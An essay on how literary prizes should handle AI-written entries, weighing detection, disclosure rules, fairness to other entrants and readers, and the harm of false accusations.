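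Organisers also shouldn't exclude a flagged writer just for having no drafts. They should interview the writer and look at any emails or notes the writer has. The Caine Prize took a month to review one story, so organisers need to leave time for these checks. In 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation planned only 29 days between announcing its shortlist and its regional winners, so it would have been better to start checking before the shortlist was public.

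### Checking entries or allowing AI

Nabeel Qureshi, whose post on X started the Commonwealth dispute, argued in the New Statesman that prizes should at least use software such as Pangram as a simple first check and have human experts investigate any story it flags. He compared this to chess, where computers have been better than people for decades. Organisers of live tournaments responded by tightening their measures against cheating, and the game is more popular than ever.

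The comparison with chess is useful, but it overstates what literary prizes can check. Officials can watch a chess game, which takes place in a room over a few hours, but writers work at home for weeks. A supervised writing session would mainly test who can write quickly. Qureshi also points out that nobody can prove cheating from a player's moves alone, since the player may just have had a good day. Similarly, a story's wording alone can't prove that its author used AI.

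The alternative is to allow AI and ask entrants to disclose how they used it. This spares the organisers most of the work of detecting AI use, though they still have to trust what entrants tell them. But writers who work without AI may have to compete with people who can produce and discard dozens of stories in the time it takes to write one. Limiting each entrant to one story, as the Hoshi award does, only partly solves this.

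A separate prize for books co-written with AI, such as the Prix Pascal, avoids that competition. But prizes still need a clear rule, because someone who used a chatbot only to check a date has to know which kind of prize to enter.

Most of the new rules are mainly about text. Under the International Booker's wording, a novelist could apparently take an entire plot from a chatbot and remain eligible, as long as the novelist wrote every sentence. De Matas thinks writers may use AI for grammar, outlining and research if they disclose it, but that asking a model for ideas gives it "authority over the creative process". Organisers who agree with him would need a rule about ideas, and none of these checks would enforce it well.

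## Whether it matters who or what wrote a winning story

These checks cost organisers money and cause honest writers some trouble, so they are worth having only if it matters who wrote a winning story. Prospect advertised its October podcast with a similar question: "Would you care if AI wrote your favourite novel?"

People who answer the question of whether it matters who or what wrote a winning story often mix up three others: whether the entrant broke a rule, whether the story is good, and whether anyone misled its readers. The answers can differ. The Ockham awards excluded books by two New Zealand writers because of their AI-made covers. One of the writers, Stephanie Johnson, denies ever using AI in her writing, according to a news report on Youboox, and the rule her book broke had nothing to do with the quality of her stories. In the Jiangsu contest, a judge encouraged Shen Yang to enter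 a machine-written story. Shen apparently broke no rule, but the other judges didn't know a machine had written it.

Two imagined entries can help test the arguments. Both are the same 4,000-word story, which a language model wrote from a 100-word prompt. One entrant signs a statement denying any use of AI, and wins. The other tells the organisers and readers that a model wrote every sentence, and wins a prize that allows it. Since the wording is identical, the two entries must be equally good.

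### The other entrants and the readers

In his newsletter, the journalist Ian Leslie argued that the reason to investigate a suspicious winner is to be fair to everyone who took the trouble to write their own story (*Why Writers Should Use AI More*, 2026). He was writing in May and assumed that ChatGPT had written Jamir Nazir's story, which Nazir denies. The Commonwealth Foundation later cleared Nazir, but Leslie's argument about fairness doesn't depend on that case.

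If a story with undisclosed AI authorship won a Commonwealth regional prize, it would take £2,500 and a good deal of attention from whoever would otherwise have won. That person would probably never find out, because the Foundation doesn't publish a full ranking. This kind of cheating is easy to dismiss as harmless because nobody can name the victim.

An entrant who lies about using a model gains an advantage that the honest entrants gave up to follow the rules. The disclosed story doesn't wrong anyone in this way, because the other entrants could have used a model too, even if they think the rule allowing it is a bad one. One could object that literary competitions are never fair, since some entrants can afford a writing course, a private editor or six months without a job. But the rules allow those advantages, and everyone knows it.

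Whether a real entrant lied depends on what the organisers asked. Nabeel Qureshi, in the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), wrote that Commonwealth entrants must affirm that they had no AI assistance, and so treated the matter as possible cheating. *The New Yorker* reported in June that the shortlisted authors had given this assurance twice, according to the extract in RealClearBooks' *Did AI Write a Prize-Winning Story?*. But the entry rule itself required only that the work be the entrant's own.

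O'Sullivan argues that reading has long relied on an unspoken guarantee that somebody thought about the words, chose them and can answer for them in public. Readers also have reason to object to an undisclosed AI-generated story, then, because it breaks this guarantee. A pseudonym or a ghostwriter also misleads readers about who made the choices, but a person still made them.

A story disclosed as AI-generated does not mislead readers about its authorship. James Daunt, who runs the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, has said he would be comfortable stocking AI-written books if they were clearly labelled, though he doubts that many people want them. Deception harms some readers more than others. Someone who reads a prize story free on a website loses half an hour, while someone who buys a novel because it won a prize also loses money.

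### What the winner did to earn the prize

In 2023 the Women's Prize, a British award for fiction by women, began requiring that each book be the work of "a single human author". A comment piece about the change in WritersServices (2023) argued that people love books partly for the complicated humans behind them. On this view, a prize recognises a person's achievement, and the text is the evidence of it.

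The science fiction writer Ted Chiang describes art as the result of many choices, which suggests a way to think about how much of the achievement belongs to the person (*The New Yorker*, quoted in Willison 2024). He says a 10,000-word story requires roughly 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the model has to fill in the rest. By this count, the person behind either imagined story made about 100 of its 4,000 choices, or 2.5%.

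Chiang admits that this is an oversimplification. Some choices matter much more than others, and a prompt could include the most important ones, such as who dies and who tells the story. Counting choices also understates the role of selection. Suppose the entrant had the model write 100 stories and submitted the best. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take nearly 27 hours, but picking the best would add only one choice to Chiang's total. An editor who did the same for a magazine would deserve some credit for taste, although nobody would call the editor the author.

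The argument is stronger for prizes that try to launch careers, because agents and publishers who notice a new winner hope for more books from the same person. If the entrant did not disclose using AI, they would be investing in a skill that the entrant may not have. Disclosure would at least let them decide whether they wanted someone who is good at directing a model.

Some prizes already reward people for directing a model and selecting from its output. David Jhave Johnston made *ReRites*, a series of twelve poetry books, by choosing and editing the output of neural networks. It won an award from the Electronic Literature Organization in 2022, according to *Award-Winning AI Literature*. Johnston openly labels the work "Human + A.I. poetry", so the judges could consider how it was made. Judges who weren't told that a model wrote a story would be praising the entrant for the model's sentences.

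### Fiction as contact with another mind

Patrick Stokes, a philosopher at Deakin University in Australia, gives a reason to care about authorship even when nobody has cheated. In ArtsHub's *AI might just have won a literary prize*, he compares a note on the fridge with a condolence card. A note about milk only has to convey information, so it doesn't matter what produced it, but a condolence card matters because the message has passed through somebody's mind. Stokes thinks novels and stories are more like the card, because readers want a brief communion with another consciousness and an AI-generated text deprives them of it.

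He supports this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a detailed rule book. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to send back correct replies. Searle concluded that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer manipulating symbols doesn't either.

Functionalists disagree, because they think that what makes something a mind is what it does, so a system that responded in all the right ways would understand. If they are right and a model is such a system, the reader of an AI story might be in contact with a mind, though not a human one. Few people on either side of the prize dispute rely on this argument. It also wouldn't excuse hiding an AI's authorship, because readers would still think they were in contact with the entrant.

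A more ordinary objection is that people often send condolence cards with a printed verse. Recipients don't usually feel cheated, because they know the sender bought the card, and choosing and signing it was still kind. It would be different if the sender claimed to have written the verse. Stokes's example therefore supports disclosure more clearly than it supports the idea that machine-written text can't mean anything to anyone.

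Leslie takes a harder line than Stokes. He writes that a story not written by a human "has no purpose", and that people lose interest, apart from some morbid curiosity, once they know a human didn't write it. The second claim seems exaggerated. In the largest experiments, an AI label lowered the ratings of creative writing by about 6%. But the participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them, and might not have chosen an AI story themselves.

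Qureshi makes a more modest version of the argument. He separates activities people do for enjoyment, such as literature, art, gardening and love, from those they do because they need the result, such as making slides. But people also read some books for a practical purpose, such as a thriller to get through a long flight, and may not care who wrote them. The argument from communion is strongest for the kind of fiction that literary prizes usually honour.

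### Struggle and "cognitive debt"

The Prospect podcast also discussed whether writing requires struggle. Stokes thinks writing should be slow and uncomfortable. A commenter on The Common Reader's *The literary world needs to wake* compared a writer who has AI finish a story to a weightlifter who lets a spotter do most of the lifting, and so can't honestly claim the full weight and stays weak.

The false claim is the same honesty problem as before, and disclosure fixes it. Staying unskilled is a separate worry, which the podcast discussed as "cognitive debt", the idea that a person who lets a machine do the thinking saves effort now but ends up with weaker skills.

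The term became widely known through *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 adults from Boston-area universities to write short essays on exam-style topics in 20 minutes each. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine, and a third no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while wearing a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers used the recordings to estimate how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was linked.

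The links in the brain were strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote anything from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The nine who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their links were weaker than those of people who had practised writing unaided.

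This is weak evidence for a lasting debt. Weaker links during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of the work at that moment, as one would expect. Only the fourth session tests what happens afterwards, and it depends on nine people who were writing without help for the first time in the experiment. The people they were compared with had already done so three times, which could explain the difference. None of the participants wrote fiction. Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

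The quotation result may be more useful to prize organizers. It supports interviewing winners, since people may barely remember a text that a model wrote for them.

If using the model left the entrants with cognitive debt, it weakened the writers of both imagined stories equally, and disclosing its use on the entry form won't restore their skill. This may be a good reason for a writer to avoid AI, but it is a reason for a prize to ban it only if the prize exists partly to train people, as many student contests do. For other prizes, effort is a poor standard. Georges Simenon, the Belgian crime writer, often finished a novel in under two weeks, and few people would think less of his books for that.

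### Dancey-Downs and the founders of the Prix Pascal

Three weeks after the podcast, Prospect published Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, which argues against prizes for AI-written books. It calls the new Prix Pascal a "dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against AI-written novels.

Her article gives three main reasons for concern about AI in literature. Passing off machine prose as human is deceitful. Authors accused of using AI, rightly or wrongly, will struggle to shake off the suspicion, which she compares to a scarlet letter. And AI companies have trained their models on books without the authors' consent, so she is unconvinced when people call these tools "ethical".

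The founders wrote in the statement launching the prize that "only the work itself matters", The Straits Times reported. They wanted fiction that "dares to do what has never been read before", and they meant the prize as a challenge to other prizes that are struggling to regulate AI.

Dancey-Downs's first two reasons don't count against the Prix Pascal. Everyone who enters says they used AI, so there is no deceit and no secret AI use to accuse them of. She reports that entrants must also submit their prompts and describe their process, which makes this prize more open about methods than almost any other. It might reduce the deceit she objects to if it drew some people away from secretly entering generated stories elsewhere, though it is too small to make much difference.

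The founders' answer that only the work matters is also flawed, because they require an AI co-writer and ask for evidence of one. That rule would exclude a brilliant novel that somebody wrote alone, so they do care how a book was written. They could more consistently argue that writing with a model is a distinct skill that deserves its own contest, as photography has contests separate from painting.

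The remaining question is whether writers consent to AI companies using their books. Dancey-Downs describes a protest book from the Don't Steal This Book campaign, with 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages. The blank pages represent what the campaign thinks will be left if the British government lets AI companies use books without permission. Writers disagree about how their own organisations should respond. In mid-October the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, helped launch a charter under which publishers and prize bodies could pledge to use AI ethically, but it withdrew about a week later because its members objected.

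The usual reply is that human writers also learn from books without asking permission. A 2023 article on the Booker Prizes website gives the example of a future model asked for a novel about a terrorist in Chicago in 1968 that blends Hilary Mantel, Cormac McCarthy and Fyodor Dostoevsky. It argues that many novels have an even odder mix of influences, and that what people call originality comes from combining existing stories and styles in new ways.

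This may be right about originality, but it doesn't address the complaint about consent. Unlike a novelist who has read Mantel, a company can turn out thousands of imitations a day and sell that ability to millions of customers, and it has to copy whole books to do so.

If the complaint is justified, it applies equally to disclosed and undisclosed stories, because disclosing the use of a model doesn't pay the writers whose books were used to train it. It would also apply to a novelist who used the same model only for research or grammar, which many prizes still permit, but not to someone who used a model whose makers had licensed every book. The complaint is therefore about how companies build particular models, and the entrant isn't the person mainly responsible for that.

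### Judging the text alone

The podcast's title, "AI has killed the author", plays on "The Death of the Author", a 1967 essay by the French critic Roland Barthes. People who think only the text should count sometimes treat Barthes as an ally.

Barthes began with a sentence from Honoré de Balzac's story "Sarrasine" that describes the femininity of a castrated singer disguised as a woman. He asked whether the speaker was the story's hero, Balzac drawing on his own experience, Balzac the author professing literary ideas about women, or the common wisdom of the time. Barthes thought nobody could ever know. He complained that critics explained books by the lives and tastes of the people who wrote them, as if the author held the one correct meaning. He preferred to see a text as a weave of quotations from a whole culture, whose many meanings come together only in the reader. He concluded that the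 reader could be born only if the Author died.

Barthes was writing about interpretation, so his argument doesn't defend entering an AI-generated story without disclosure, even though his description of a text as a weave of quotations sounds a bit like the output of a language model. One can agree that Balzac's intentions don't settle what "Sarrasine" means and still think it would be wrong to give Balzac's royalties to someone else. O'Sullivan similarly notes that Barthes rejected the author's authority over a text's meaning in order to free the reader, whereas nobody writes machine prose in the usual sense. A prize also requires an author in a way that interpretation doesn't, because somebody has to receive the money.

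The Commonwealth judges first read every story without the author's name, but this doesn't mean that the organisers think only the text matters. Hiding names prevents favouritism. Universities also mark exam scripts anonymously, and they still punish a student who sends a friend to sit the exam.

Judging by the text alone makes more sense when a story's use of AI is disclosed. If a prize allows AI and everybody knows it, the panel can reasonably choose the best-written story and ignore who or what wrote it.

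### Editors and other tools

Another defence is that writers have always had help. Ezra Pound, for example, cut the draft of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* by about half, and Eliot later dedicated the poem to him. Few readers think Pound's cuts make Eliot any less the author.

Light use of AI seems comparable to help from a human editor, or even more trivial. Philippe Jaenada, who won the Goncourt in November, said that AI wrote only half a sentence of his novel, according to RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026). It would be strange to object to ChatGPT writing that half-sentence but accept Pound cutting half of a poem.

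But this defence doesn't cover the two imagined stories. Pound edited lines that Eliot had already written, and the poem that remained was still mostly Eliot's. In the imagined stories, the model wrote every line and the entrant supplied a paragraph of instructions. The entrant was more like a publisher who commissions a book. There is no exact point at which help becomes authorship, but these two entries are clearly the model's work.

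Eliot's dedication of *The Waste Land* acknowledged Pound's part in the poem, although readers couldn't see how large it was until the drafts appeared decades later. Writers usually don't mention ordinary editing because readers assume it happened. Readers don't yet assume that a model wrote the whole story, so the entrant has to tell them.

### Judges who admired bad prose

Some critics think the quality of a winning story matters more than who or what wrote it. Before Nazir was cleared, a critic in the New Statesman argued that the main problem with his story was that it read like AI writing, rather than that AI had generated it. On this view, the judges were wrong to reward wooden rhetoric, and would have been just as wrong if a person had written every word.

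The critic blames a confusion between form and content. When asked for something subtle, a model writes at length about how quietly everything hums, and a careless judge mistakes this for quiet writing. The critic says publishers make a similar mistake when they choose books for their subject matter. The critic knows a writer who submitted a carefully crafted period drama set in France and was asked to consider writing a gay romance loosely based on a television series about ice hockey.

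*Ce qu'écrire veut dire (au temps de l'IA)* (Leclair, 2026) made a related argument in France in February, before the Commonwealth dispute. Leclair thinks people fear the wrong thing, because AI doesn't threaten the need for literature, though it may threaten a publishing industry that cares mainly about the story a book tells and forgets the act of writing.

The June *New Yorker* essay also complained about the prose of Nazir's story, including its "general unreadability". It quoted the narrator's explanation of the name Zoongie, "maybe rain took a shape and decided to keep it".

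A big advantage of this position is that anyone can judge the story by reading it, without a detector or drafts, whether or not Nazir told the truth. But the New Statesman critic goes too far in blaming Britain's literary establishment and prize panels full of television personalities. The Commonwealth judges came from five regions, and the one who praised Nazir's "restraint and quiet authority" is a Jamaican writer. One disputed story is also weak evidence about a whole industry. Louise Doughty, the chair, continued to defend the story after the review, and Repeating Islands reports that she described the judges as hugely proud.

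Authorship still matters when the judging is bad. If the imagined story is poor, it shouldn't win in either version, but the entrant who lied has done something wrong that the other hasn't, and that is also true if the story is superb. Leslie makes the opposite mistake to the critic when he says that quality comes second to human authorship. Under his principle, both versions are equally objectionable, so it can't explain why the undisclosed one is worse.

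The complaint that machine fiction is bad may also stop being true. Qureshi pointed out in May that there was no AI *Ulysses*, but Thomas had predicted in 2023 that a computer would eventually write something like *Ulysses*, "only better". If that happens, prize organisers will still have to decide whether entrants may claim to have written machine fiction.

### The harm of a false accusation

Someone could think undisclosed AI use is wrong but that hunting for it does more damage. Sam Leith, literary editor of *The Spectator*, warned in May that amid AI paranoia, a couple of people's strong intuitions were enough to cause a stampede. O'Sullivan had a similar worry about public accusations based on a detector's score.

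An AI-generated winner harms many people a little and one unknown runner-up more. The harm from a false accusation falls almost entirely on the accused writer. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denied using AI and was cleared by the Caine Prize, feared for his career. Even Johnson, whom the awards hadn't accused of using AI in her stories, found that discussion of her new book had become a conversation about "bloody AI, which I hate".

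How sure an accuser should be depends on how the two harms compare. Suppose that publicly accusing an honest writer is *k* times as bad as leaving an AI-generated winner unexposed, and that *p* is the probability that AI wrote the story. Staying silent then has an expected harm of *p*, and accusing has an expected harm of *k* × (1 − *p*). Accusing is the less harmful choice only if:

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

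If a false accusation is ten times as bad as missing an AI-generated story, the accuser should be at least 91% sure. If it is 100 times as bad, the accuser should be at least 99% sure. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written story in 100 and a fifth of all entries are AI-generated, a flag meets the 91% standard but not the 99% one. If only 1% of entries are AI-generated, it meets neither.

People will disagree about *k*. Someone who fears that readers will stop trusting prizes will choose a lower number than someone who has watched a friend go through a month of suspicion. The formula also applies to a private request for drafts, which does an honest writer far less harm. If such a request is only a quarter as bad as missing an AI-generated winner, an organiser needs to be 20% sure that the story is AI-generated before asking.
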